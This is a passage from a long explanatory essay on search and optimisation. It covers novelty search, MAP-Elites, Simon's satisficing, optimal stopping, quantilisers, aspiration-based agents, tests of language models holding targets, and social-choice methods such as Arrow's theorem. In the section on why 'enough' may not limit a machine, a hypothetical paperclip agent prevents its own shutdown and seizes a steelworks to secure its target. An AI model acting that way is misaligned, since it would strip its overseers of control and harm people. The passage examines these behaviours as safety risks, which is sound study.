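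Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. In a repeat of one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but developers have released stronger models since. The 2024 claim has held up reasonably well for whole research programmes, since no system in these cases chose an important question and then answered it to experts' satisfaction. The claim looks weaker for smaller choices within a project, such as which hypothesis to try first. Nearly every test supplies the question, so a system that could pick good ones would have had few chances to show it.

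### When the score leads the wrong way

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that building on the attempts closest to a goal can prevent a search from ever reaching it, even when the goal is settled and closeness can be measured. They work in evolutionary computation, which develops solutions by randomly changing candidates and keeping those with the best scores.

They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable search that follows the objective is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. A Chinese finger trap is deceptive because pulling the fingers apart seems the most direct way to free them but only tightens the trap. The wearer has to push them further in first.

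Suppose a robot has to cross a maze, and its score is 20 minus its final distance from the exit in metres. It starts 10 metres from the exit, with a score of 10. A dead end leads to within 2 metres of the exit, for a score of 18. The only open route first leads 15 metres away, for a score of 5. A search that keeps the highest-scoring robots will fill up with robots stuck in the dead end and discard every robot that has found the start of the open route.

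This differs from Goodhart's law, because the highest score, 20, does go to a robot that reaches the exit. The scores are misleading only as a guide to which unsuccessful robots to build on. The editorial *To know the objective is not (necessarily) to know the objective function* (2018) makes a similar distinction and suggests looking for a better function to guide the search, perhaps through another search. For the maze, distance to the exit along the corridors would work well, since it falls steadily as the robot follows the open route, but calculating it requires already knowing the way through.

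### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores how close a robot gets to the exit and rewards it for ending up somewhere new. In their experiment, a small neural network controls each robot, and the search proceeds in five steps:

1. Let every robot run for a fixed time and record its behaviour, here the place where it stops.
2. Compare that place with where other robots in the current population have stopped, and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were new at the time.
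3. Give the robot a novelty score, and add its behaviour to the archive if the score is high enough.
4. Breed the next robots from those with the highest novelty scores, with random changes to their networks.
5. Stop if a robot has reached the exit. Otherwise repeat.

The novelty score of a robot x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ:

novelty(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k

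With k = 2, a robot that stops 0.1 and 0.3 metres from its two nearest predecessors scores 0.2, while one whose distances are 4 and 6 metres scores 5. (Lehman and Stanley used squared distances in the maze.) Stopping in the dead end soon earns a low score, because many robots have already stopped there. The networks also start small and gain connections over time, so the search tends to use up simple behaviours, such as driving into the nearest wall, before it reaches more complicated ones.

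They compared this method with a search that rewarded closeness to the exit and another that chose parents at random. The number of runs that solved each maze was:

| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

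On the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than selecting at random. (Another passage of the paper gives four successes for that method instead of three, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Even on the medium maze, rewarding closeness needed about three times as many trials as novelty search.

Lehman and Stanley also tried both methods on a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. The robots bred for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for those bred for distance, and the best walked 13.7 metres against 6.8. Falling forwards can earn a good distance score at first, but it doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling until few are left, and then a robot has to stay upright to do anything different.

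Later experiments confirmed that closeness to the goal is a misleading guide in mazes like these, though novelty search didn't always do as well. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that novelty search solved a very hard maze in 85 of 100 runs, while the search for closeness never solved it. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), novelty search solved the hardest maze in only 14 of 50 runs, but the search for closeness again never solved it.

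### The argument against planning for greatness

Lehman and Stanley drew a much broader conclusion from such results, and presented it to general readers in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. The central claim, which they had already made in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), is that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." The intermediate steps towards an ambitious goal, which they call stepping stones, often look nothing like the goal. Vacuum tubes, for example, made the first electronic computers possible, but the people who developed them weren't trying to build computers. A 19th-century funder who backed only inventions that resembled a computer would have passed them over. Lehman and Stanley therefore advise pursuing what is new and interesting, and letting goals emerge along the way.

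Some of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of variations. Woolley and Stanley took pictures bred this way and set them as targets for an algorithm that rewarded similarity. According to *NOVELEAT*, a student paper, the algorithm couldn't recreate them at the same level of sophistication. Woolley and Stanley also point to natural evolution, which produced flight and human intelligence without either as an objective.

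The Picbreeder result shows that resemblance to a finished picture can be a poor guide to making it, even when a route is known to exist. But the site's visitors judged every generation by taste, so the experiment compares one kind of evaluation with another. It also tested pictures that people had already found indirectly, and others might have been easier to reach directly.

Evolution is an even weaker argument for searching without an objective. A search without a target can't fail to reach one, and whatever it produces may look impressive afterwards. A method that reliably discovers something remarkable about one disease would be little help to a hospital that needs a treatment for a different one.

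Ambitious objectives sometimes succeed, as AlphaFold's did. Lehman and Stanley could reply that AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had collected over decades, mostly while studying other questions, and that by 2020 the remaining problem was small enough to tackle directly. This is plausible, but it weakens their practical advice. If objectives work once the stepping stones are in place, people need to judge when that is, and a general warning against objectives doesn't help them. The argument is most useful to someone who funds many projects, since supporting some without a defined target risks little if the others have one.

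### What novelty search still depends on

Novelty search is also a form of optimisation, since it breeds from the robots that score highest on novelty. Unlike an ordinary objective, the novelty score doesn't measure progress towards the exit, and it changes as the archive grows, so no behaviour keeps a high score for long. The researcher still has a goal, because she has to check whether each robot has reached the exit to know when to stop. Lehman and Stanley warn against reading their results as proof that novelty is better than objectives.

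Somebody also has to define behaviour. Lehman and Stanley investigated this by repeating the hard maze with different descriptions:

- When they recorded each robot's position 200 times during a run, instead of only at the end, the search still solved the maze without a significant loss of speed.
- When they divided the maze into a 4 × 4 grid and treated all robots in a square as identical, the search took about three times as many trials.
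- When they described a robot only by its distance from the exit, the search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs.

The last description fails because it treats robots in different places as alike. A robot that has found the start of the open route gets the same description as one stuck in a distant corner if both are 15 metres from the exit. Final position works well because getting through a maze means reaching the right place. If the researchers had recorded how often each robot turned left, the search might have kept producing new patterns of turning. So whoever chooses the description supplies knowledge about the problem that an objective would otherwise have to contain.

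Even a good description doesn't help if there are too many ways to be different. With two outer walls gone, a robot could wander off into empty space and stop somewhere new each time without exploring the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 achieved by rewarding closeness to the goal. Most real research resembles the open maze more than the closed one. A chemist can make endless new mixtures, and almost all of them are useless. Lehman and Stanley also acknowledge that novelty search doesn't reward improving a solution once it has found one.

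### Keeping the best of each kind

Researchers have combined novelty with an objective, because a search for novelty alone wanders and a search for the objective alone gets stuck. In one early experiment that Lehman and Stanley cite, Jean-Baptiste Mouret found that rewarding only novelty solved the maze fastest, while also rewarding closeness to the goal led to more exact solutions. Quality-diversity methods go further and keep the best candidate of each of many different kinds.

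The best-known version, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells. It picks a stored candidate at random, changes it slightly, tests the result and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. The new candidate is kept if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant. In the example maze, each cell could be a square of floor. The robot at the start of the open route scores only 5, but it is kept because it isn't compared with the robots in the dead end, which score 18. Its descendants can then explore the rest of the route.

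The result is a collection of solutions, which is useful if circumstances change. If a six-legged robot breaks a leg, an engineer with a thousand different ways for it to walk could look for one that hardly uses that leg. But people have to choose both the score and the features that define the cells, and the collection can become too large to manage. Six features with ten levels each make a million cells. Goodhart's law can also still apply within each cell if the objective is faulty.

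Recent AI systems use similar archives, including AlphaEvolve's database. DeepMind compared AlphaEvolve with a version that always started from the same program, which shows the value of building on earlier results but doesn't isolate the contribution of variety. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code, so it can return to an older agent when newer ones stop improving. Its developers reported that it outperformed both a version without this open-ended exploration and a version without self-modification. Kirgis and his colleagues note, though, that it keeps agents according to their scores on two programming benchmarks, and that some parts of the search process never change. People still decided what to score, even though an agent can find unexpected ways to improve its score.

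An archive might also have helped the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which abandoned their most ambitious hypotheses after small, inconclusive experiments and never returned to them. But the agents would have needed a way to tell which abandoned ideas deserved another try. The AI reviewers might have judged this, but they rejected every draft in the agents' own reviews. Since both final papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether those reviewers recognise good research or would have rejected anything.

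## Satisficing, or choosing an option that is good enough

When the research agent in Kirgis and colleagues' test cut its exploration short, there was no way to know how much better a method it would have found by continuing. Anyone who searches has to stop without knowing this. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon suggested that people stop at the first option that is good enough, which he later called satisficing. Some philosophers defend satisficing even when a better option is available, and some AI researchers hope that machines built to satisfice would do less damage than machines built to maximise.

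### Searching until an option is acceptable

To maximise, a person needs a complete ranking of outcomes and some idea of how likely each one is under every option. Simon found no evidence that people make the calculations this requires in complicated choices. In his simpler procedure, a person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and the boundary between them is her aspiration level. She examines options one at a time and takes the first one with a satisfactory outcome.

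In his example, a seller considers $15,000 an acceptable price for her house. Suppose she receives one offer a week and must answer each one before the next arrives. She refuses $12,000 and then $14,000, and accepts $16,000 in the third week without working out whether a fourth buyer might pay $18,000.

Simon thought a person's aspiration level rises when she finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she struggles to find any. A seller who began by asking $20,000 might come down to $15,000 after a month of low offers. She could also keep her standard and search more widely, for instance by advertising in another town. The more persistent she is, the more she relies on widening the search instead of lowering the standard.

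Someone can also set several aspiration levels at once. A person looking for a job might require a certain salary, a tolerable climate and pleasant work, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. Satisficing therefore doesn't need a single score for each option, which is hard to give when options are incommensurable. But the job she accepts may not even be maximal in Sen's sense, because one she hasn't seen yet could be better in every respect.

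In a linear program, satisficing turns the objective into one more constraint. If Stigler had asked only for an adequate diet costing no more than $40 a year, his own diet would have qualified, and the clerks would not have needed to improve on it. Satisficing can save much more work in chess. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ lines of play, but that a player looking for a clearly winning position rather than the best move could examine fewer than 100.

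In a sequel the next year, he applied the idea to an animal that wanders until it sees food and then goes to it. Suppose it has a 5% chance of seeing food at each step and can take 100 steps without eating. Its chance of starving before the next meal is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The animal can survive there without planning the best route between meals, but if it had only a 1% chance of seeing food at each step, its chance of starving before the next meal would be about 37%. So whether a simple rule is good enough depends on the environment.

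### Calculating when to stop

If the seller knows the odds, she can calculate which offers to accept. This is called optimal stopping, and Simon worked it out for the house in an appendix. Suppose that each week's offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and that she has to sell by the fourth week. Her acceptance price each week should equal what she can expect to get by refusing, so she calculates backwards from the end:

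- In week 4 she has to take whatever comes, which averages $15,000.
- In week 3 she should therefore refuse anything below $15,000. Half the time she gets $16,000 or $18,000, and otherwise she expects $15,000 from week 4, so her average is $16,000.
- In week 2 her acceptance price is $16,000, and the same calculation gives an average of $16,500.
- In week 1 her acceptance price is $16,500, and she can expect $16,875 overall.

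A satisficer who asks for $15,000 in each of the first three weeks also uses a threshold, but she doesn't derive it from the odds. She gets $16,750 on average, only $125 less than the optimum.

If each week the house stays unsold costs the seller $600, the best acceptance prices fall to $15,450, $15,100 and $14,400. In each of those weeks the seller should then accept $16,000 or $18,000 and refuse anything lower, which is what the satisficer already does. Many economists conclude from cases like this that satisficing is ordinary optimisation once we count the cost of searching. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* describes rules of thumb, such as saving 10% of one's income every month, as ways to economise on gathering information and thinking. George Stigler, who also worked on the diet problem, helped found the economics of search in 1961 with a study of how many prices a buyer should compare.

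### The regress reply

Working out the best amount of search also takes time or money. Suppose waiting costs the seller nothing, and a valuer offers to tell her the odds for $200. The information would raise her average price by only $125, so she should refuse, but she can't calculate that figure without knowing the odds. She could first estimate whether the advice is worth buying, but that also takes time, and she would have to decide how much to spend on it. If she had to show that every decision was optimal before making it, she would never begin.

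The regress shows that nobody can optimise at every level, since at some point a person has to follow a rule without having shown that it is the best one. But the rule may still be the best one. A seller may have learned a good rule from experience, as Lieder and Griffiths assume people learn their mental strategies, and an economist who knows the odds may find it optimal.

An economist can also make almost any stopping point look optimal by assuming a suitable search cost. If the seller takes the first offer of $12,000, the economist can assume that her search cost was very high. As with the objectives that psychologists choose after seeing the data, this assumption explains her choice only if somebody has measured the cost independently.

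Simon accepted that a seller could set her aspiration level rationally if she knew enough, but he objected that she would need almost complete information about future offers. Suppose she calculates her acceptance prices as above, but the market has fallen and offers are now equally likely to be $11,000, $12,000, $13,000 or $14,000. If she sticks to her plan, she refuses everything until week 4 and averages $12,500. If she lowers her aspiration level to $13,000 after a disappointing offer in the first week, she averages $13,250. An optimiser could also revise her estimates of the odds, but she would need a view of how markets change, whereas the satisficer only has to notice that her standard is too high.

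### Refusing something better

Suppose a seller receives two offers on the same day, one of $16,000 and one of $25,000. Both are satisfactory, but taking the lower one would be odd. Simon answered that offers often come one at a time, and that sorting them only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation if extra money beyond some point matters little. Neither answer gives the seller a reason to prefer $16,000 when she has both offers.

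The philosopher Michael Slote went further in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). He argued that a person can reasonably decline something better even when she would lose nothing by accepting it. Someone who has had a good lunch may turn down an afternoon snack that she would enjoy because she is fine as she is. She isn't worried about her weight or saving her appetite for dinner. Slote thinks we would call her moderate rather than irrational.

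The example is persuasive partly because the snack matters so little. A critic can also say that the person who refuses it values moderation, in which case refusing is the best option for her and she is maximising after all. Slote intends the example to exclude this, but our sympathy for her may still depend on assuming that she values moderation.

The stakes are much higher when other people bear the loss. Some moral philosophers hold that an act is right if its consequences are good enough, so people need not do as much good as they can. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), Ben Bradley objects that every version of this view he can formulate permits people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. Suppose a rescue boat is about to save ten people, and saving eight would be good enough. The view would allow a bystander to sabotage the boat so that only eight survive, even if this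 benefits nobody. Bradley argues that the problem remains even if the view allows people to do less than the best only to avoid a personal sacrifice.

His objection doesn't affect satisficing as a rule for ending a search, since the seller can stop looking once she is offered $16,000 and still take the better of two offers she already has. But it is a strong reason not to treat all satisfactory options as equally acceptable when the chooser knows which is better. Sometimes she knows only which option scores higher. By Goodhart's law, a very high score on a proxy may be a sign that something has gone wrong, so a chooser with a faulty objective can have a good reason to refuse the option with the highest score.

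### Robust satisficing

In *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2011), Barry Schwartz, Yakov Ben-Haim and Clifford Dacso recommend satisficing to people who can't put meaningful probabilities on outcomes. A person using robust satisficing decides what result would be good enough, then chooses the option that would still produce it if her estimates were wrong by the largest possible margin. That margin is the option's robustness:

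robustness = the largest error h such that every error up to h still gives an acceptable result

Suppose a farmer is choosing between two varieties of wheat. With the forecast rainfall, variety A would yield 10 tonnes and variety B 8 tonnes. For every 10% shortfall in rain, A loses 4 tonnes and B loses 1. If she needs 6 tonnes, she can tolerate a shortfall of 10% with A and 20% with B, so she should plant B. If she needs 9 tonnes, she should plant A, which tolerates a shortfall of 2.5%, because B wouldn't produce enough even with the forecast rain.

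This method also maximises something, namely robustness, as Schwartz and his colleagues say. It replaces an objective that requires probabilities with one that doesn't, which is useful when nobody knows the probabilities. But like any objective, robustness can leave things out. Yields above 6 tonnes don't count towards it, so the farmer would choose B even if A would earn her far more in a normal year. It also depends on which errors she considers. B might cope with less rain than A but be more vulnerable to pests, and she would then need some way to compare a shortfall in rain with an outbreak of pests. She could satisfice on robustness too, by accepting any variety that tolerates a 15% shortfall, but she would have to choose that threshold.

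### Why "enough" may not limit a machine

Giving a machine a fixed target, instead of having it produce as much as possible, doesn't limit what it might do to make sure it reaches the target. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it makes 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise, and it maximises its average score. The score can't exceed 1, but the average is the probability that the agent succeeds, which it can nearly always raise a little. It could count the paperclips again, make spares, build a second factory in case the first burns down, and stop anyone from switching it off.

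An agent could instead accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success, which removes the incentive to pursue more certainty. However, bending wire by hand and seizing a steelworks might both meet that threshold, and the rule doesn't favour either. People rarely face this problem because they think of ordinary plans first. A machine that considers plans in a different order may find the plan to seize the steelworks first, much as Dantzig's computer proposed bouillon cubes when he used it to plan his diet.

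### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to build ordinary behaviour into the rule. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a machine that is supposed to make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash. Her quantiliser needs a trusted base distribution D, such as the plans that human traders would make. It ranks these plans by their scores, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its probability under D. If q is 1, it imitates the traders, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to plans that a trader might make.

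The main advantage of a quantiliser is a limit on hidden harm, which follows from its definition. When the quantiliser discards the other plans, the probabilities of those that remain grow by a factor of 1/q, so no plan a can have a probability Q(a) greater than D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the cost of plan a that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then:

expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under D

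Suppose one in a million of the traders' plans would cause a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser chooses a disastrous plan at most 100 times as often, or at most once in 10,000 choices. It chooses one that often if every disastrous plan is in the top 1%. The bound holds however badly the designer has specified the score, whereas a maximiser might choose a disastrous plan every time.

*When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy can guarantee a better worst-case result than quantilising. If a strategy makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D, all the hidden cost might lie in that plan. Quantilising achieves the highest score among the strategies that stay within this limit. *Explained simply quantilizers* presents this theorem as more important than the general idea of staying close to safe behaviour,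 which developers already follow when they penalise a language model for departing from its original version. That penalty can be very small even when training makes an enormous error 100,000 times as common, whereas a quantiliser with q = 0.01 can make it at most 100 times as common.

### Choosing q, and trusting the base

A small q gives a higher score but a weaker guarantee. The table assumes that scores under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the average hidden cost is 0.02.

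| Fraction q | Average score | Largest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.2. But the designer can't find that value without estimating the average hidden cost, and if that cost were 0.5 or more, she should simply imitate the traders.

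*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a similar rule to an agent that receives false rewards in some states. Suppose the agent observes rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 across 10,000 states, and at most 100 of those rewards are false. A maximiser goes to the state with the highest observed reward, where the true reward may be 0. An agent that picks at random among the 1,000 states with observed rewards of at least 0.9 has at least a 90% chance of choosing one whose observed reward is true, so its true reward averages at least 0.81.

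The guarantee weakens with repetition. Over 10,000 independent choices, traders with a disaster rate of one in a million have about a 1% chance of causing at least one disaster. For the quantiliser, the chance could be as high as 63%. The risk can also depend on whether the agent quantilises each day separately or the plan as a whole. Suppose that a crash requires two unusual trades on successive days, and that traders make each one independently with a probability of one in 1,000, so the base rate of crashes is one in a million. If the agent quantilises each day separately with q = 0.01, it may make each trade one time in ten, and so cause a crash once in 100 attempts. Quantilising the two-day plan as a whole keeps the limit at one in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, and its algorithm suggests that quantilising them is not fundamentally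 harder than optimising.

The guarantee also depends on the assumption that hidden effects are never beneficial. If some of the traders' plans do great unmeasured good that offsets great unmeasured harm from others, the average hidden effect under D can be small, but the quantiliser might still favour the harmful plans and drop the beneficial ones. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

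*Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether the method offers much even when its assumptions hold, because a quantiliser is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilising also needs a lot of computing, since the simplest approximation with q = 0.01 draws 100 plans and keeps only the best. A quantiliser that imitates people is therefore most useful for tasks where the best plan out of 100 is noticeably better than a typical one. It would be a poor way to find something like AlphaEvolve's matrix method, which mathematicians had failed to find in more than 50 years.

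Choosing at random doesn't remove the tendency towards extreme means either. If most of the highest-scoring human plans involve gaining influence over other people, most of the quantiliser's plans will too. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses quantilisers, alongside maximisers, as decision rules that can be redirected by changing the goal.

### Aiming for a range

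Quantilisers still favour actions with higher scores, unlike the agent that Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The agent's user lists several quantities to measure and states which combinations of their expected totals are acceptable, and the agent never combines the quantities into one score. For example, the user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, costing no more than €1 each.

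Before acting, the agent works out which expected totals it can still achieve after each action. It then chooses an action and sets a suitable target for the next step. If its preferred action can't meet the target, the agent sometimes takes another action that misses in the opposite direction, so that the average is right. Suppose it wants six apples on average. A small orchard can supply up to four, and a large one supplies between eight and twelve. The agent goes to the small orchard half the time, aiming for four, and to the large one the other half, aiming for eight.

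An agent can average exactly six apples per trip without ever bringing home six. The guarantee covers only expected totals, so a user who cares about each trip must also ask for low variance. For the same reason, an agent aiming to keep a patient's average temperature normal might allow a fever one day and a chill the next.

Many actions can usually meet the target, so the agent can choose among them based on safety. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that resemble a default way of behaving and avoiding situations where a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against strictly minimising these measures of risk, since that would reintroduce optimisation. They recommend choosing partly at random instead, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

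The main algorithm requires a finite model of the environment with known probabilities, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. Dima and colleagues report promising early experiments with learning from experience, but only for a single quantity. The user also has to know which quantities to list. The fruit buyer's target doesn't mention ripeness, so an average of ten rotten apples would satisfy it.

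### Whether language models can hold a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep a quantity at a target, as the body does with its temperature. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, and random events moved the quantity up or down. The model's reward at each step fell as the quantity moved away from the target in either direction. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini were each tested in ten trials.

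Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two independent targets, they often neglected one quantity and kept increasing the other. In one trial, GPT-4o mini held both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one of them until it was 227 units too high. In another, it raised its consumption by five units at almost every step, from 15 to 325, and overshot the target by nearly 11,000.

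Another task rewarded models for dividing ten units between two goods at each step, with each extra unit of a good worth less the more of it they already had. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split in one trial, but from the eleventh step it nearly always gave all ten units to the same good. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goods helped a lot but didn't eliminate the problem.

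Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to a runaway optimiser, but the models were not maximising their reward, which fell as they overshot. They may instead have been copying their own recent actions, which the researchers also consider. The experiment therefore shows that telling a model when to stop may not be enough, but it is weaker evidence that the model has a hidden tendency to maximise. The published trials are also examples of failures, reported without total scores. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

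*SimulCost* (2026) examines a more practical case, in which language models had to choose settings for physics simulations, such as how fine a grid to use, and each attempt added to the total cost. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that some reached an adequate solution early but kept looking for the "optimal solution", although the instructions said that every attempt would cost more. Others chose grids far finer than the task required. Some models stopped too early, accepting the first stable answer despite signs that a cheaper setting might work. Like Simon's seller, these models needed to judge how much further search was worth, and an instruction to save money didn't enable them to do so.

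### Applying "enough" to an economy

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose satisficing for whole economies that use AI. They argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth will tend to pursue growth too, at the expense of people and the environment. They would replace that goal with the Doughnut, a framework by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum that people need in areas such as health, education and employment, and its outer ring marks limits on environmental damage, including climate change and water use. They say the economy should stay between the two, with help from policies such as caps on data centres' energy use.

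In this proposal, a surplus in one area, such as education, can't make up for a shortfall in another, such as water, as it might if a planner added everything into one score. The environmental limits also differ from Simon's aspiration levels in that a planner can't safely relax them just because they are hard to meet.

O'Neill and colleagues say that it is harder to imagine an AI causing a catastrophe if its task is to bring the world inside the Doughnut than if its task is to maximise GDP. That is plausible, since a limit on water use rules out some of the worst ways to raise production. But an agent told to meet the thresholds could still use extreme means, such as taking control of governments that resist, unless another threshold protected self-government.

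The thresholds also give little guidance until the world has met them all. According to O'Neill and colleagues, humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, while billions of people can't meet their essential needs. They describe a hypothetical future in which AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. In this future, AI also reduces pressure on land but uses more water and adds to climate change. The Doughnut shows each change separately but doesn't determine whether this future is better than the present. A government choosing between reducing unemployment and reducing water use still needs a way to set priorities.

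If every threshold could be met, many different economies would qualify, with different working hours, kinds of work and distributions of wealth above the minimum. O'Neill and colleagues want communities to decide what is enough through democratic deliberation, for example in citizens' assemblies. Participants will disagree about where to set the thresholds and which shortfall to tackle first, and satisficing has no method for resolving these disagreements.

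## Pluralist methods for several objectives and several people's values

The citizens' assemblies that O'Neill and colleagues propose would have to deal with both conflicts among each member's own objectives, such as jobs and clean water, and disagreements between members. A person can resolve conflicts among her own objectives by making up her mind, but a group needs a procedure for deciding together.

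### One person with several objectives

A tenant might score flats from 0 to 1 for quiet and for closeness to work. One flat is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the flats that no other flat improves on in this way. If the two scores cover everything she cares about, she can discard all the other flats without deciding how to weigh quiet against closeness to work.

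Three flats remain:

| Flat | Quiet | Closeness to work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

One way to choose is scalarisation, which means turning several objectives into one. The commonest form is a weighted sum, which gives quiet a weight w between 0 and 1 and gives closeness the remainder:

score = w × quiet + (1 − w) × closeness

Flat A scores w, flat B scores 1 − w, and flat C scores 0.4 whatever the weight. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never wins. Yet some people would rent C, because A means a dreadful commute and B means sleepless nights. On a graph, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum can't select a point there. If C scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

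The problem comes from adding the scores, and some other ways of combining them into a single number avoid it. Multiplying them gives C 0.16 and the other flats 0, and scoring each flat by its worse feature also puts C first. A designer who keeps adding the scores, tries every possible weight and never sees a compromise may wrongly conclude that none exists.

The main alternatives ask the tenant for different things:

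| Method | What she has to supply | Which flat she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A weight for each objective | A or B, never C |
| Thresholds | A minimum for each objective | C, if both minimums are above 0 and no higher than 0.4 |
| Strict priority | An order of importance | A if quiet comes first, B if closeness does |
| Looking at the front | A judgement about these particular flats | Any of the three |

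Thresholds work like a satisficer's aspiration levels. They can leave several flats, or none if she asks for at least 0.5 on both objectives. Strict priority ignores the less important objective unless flats tie on the more important one. Looking at the front lets her choose without stating a general rule, and she may find out what she wants by seeing what is available. But the front can contain many options, especially when there are more objectives. Among 1,000 options with independent random scores, it contains about 7 on average with two objectives, 29 with three and 157 with five.

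Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, recommend a similar approach to comparing language models. They point out that developers often settle the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness implicitly, through the mix of training data. They want tests to report each score separately, so that anyone who combines the scores must do so openly and others can combine them differently.

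### What multi-objective reinforcement learning adds

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several rewards at each step instead of one. A delivery robot might get one reward for speed and another for saving energy. It can then learn a set of policies that cover different trade-offs, or a single policy that takes the weight on each reward as an input. Either way, its owner can choose more speed on a busy day without retraining it.

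Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, consider these tools valuable once somebody has specified the objectives and how to choose among the results. The designer still has to decide what to reward and which requirements are constraints that no gain elsewhere can offset.

The designer also has to decide whether to combine the rewards before or after averaging over journeys. Suppose three delivery routes have the same scores as the three flats, with speed in place of quiet and energy saving in place of closeness. A robot that picks A or B at random averages 0.5 on each objective. If the designer averages each objective first and then takes the lower average, random switching scores 0.5 and beats route C, which scores 0.4. If she takes the lower score for each journey first and then averages, switching scores 0 and C wins. She could describe either method as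 aiming to do well on the worse objective, but the two methods would produce different robots.

### Arrow's theorem

The university applicant whose preferences went round in a circle chose whichever university won on most of her criteria. If three people held the rankings those criteria gave, majority voting would produce the same circle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem isn't limited to majority voting.

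His theorem concerns rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce a group ranking, which must be complete and transitive. In their usual modern form, his conditions are:

- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- *Unanimity:* if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
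- *No dictator:* there is nobody whose preferences the group always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

For any finite group of two or more people, no rule meets all four.

The Borda count, for example, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three options, each person gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. If three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B beats A by 7 points to 6. If those two change their ranking to B, A, C, then A beats B by 8 to 7, even though nobody has changed their preference between A and B.

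This matters for language models because RLHF with several people's judgements amounts to a Borda count, as research cited in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) has shown. Which of two answers a model learns to favour can therefore depend on which other answers were in the comparison.

Avoiding the theorem's conclusion requires giving up one of its conditions. If the options lie along a line, such as tax rates, and everyone likes a rate less the further it is from her favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people never produces a cycle. A group can also accept a rule that leaves some options unranked, or ask how strongly people prefer one option to another, which rankings don't show.

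### Adding up people's utilities

The economist John Harsanyi took the last of these routes in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group follows any unanimous preference, including preferences among gambles. With shared beliefs about probabilities, the group must then maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities:

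U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

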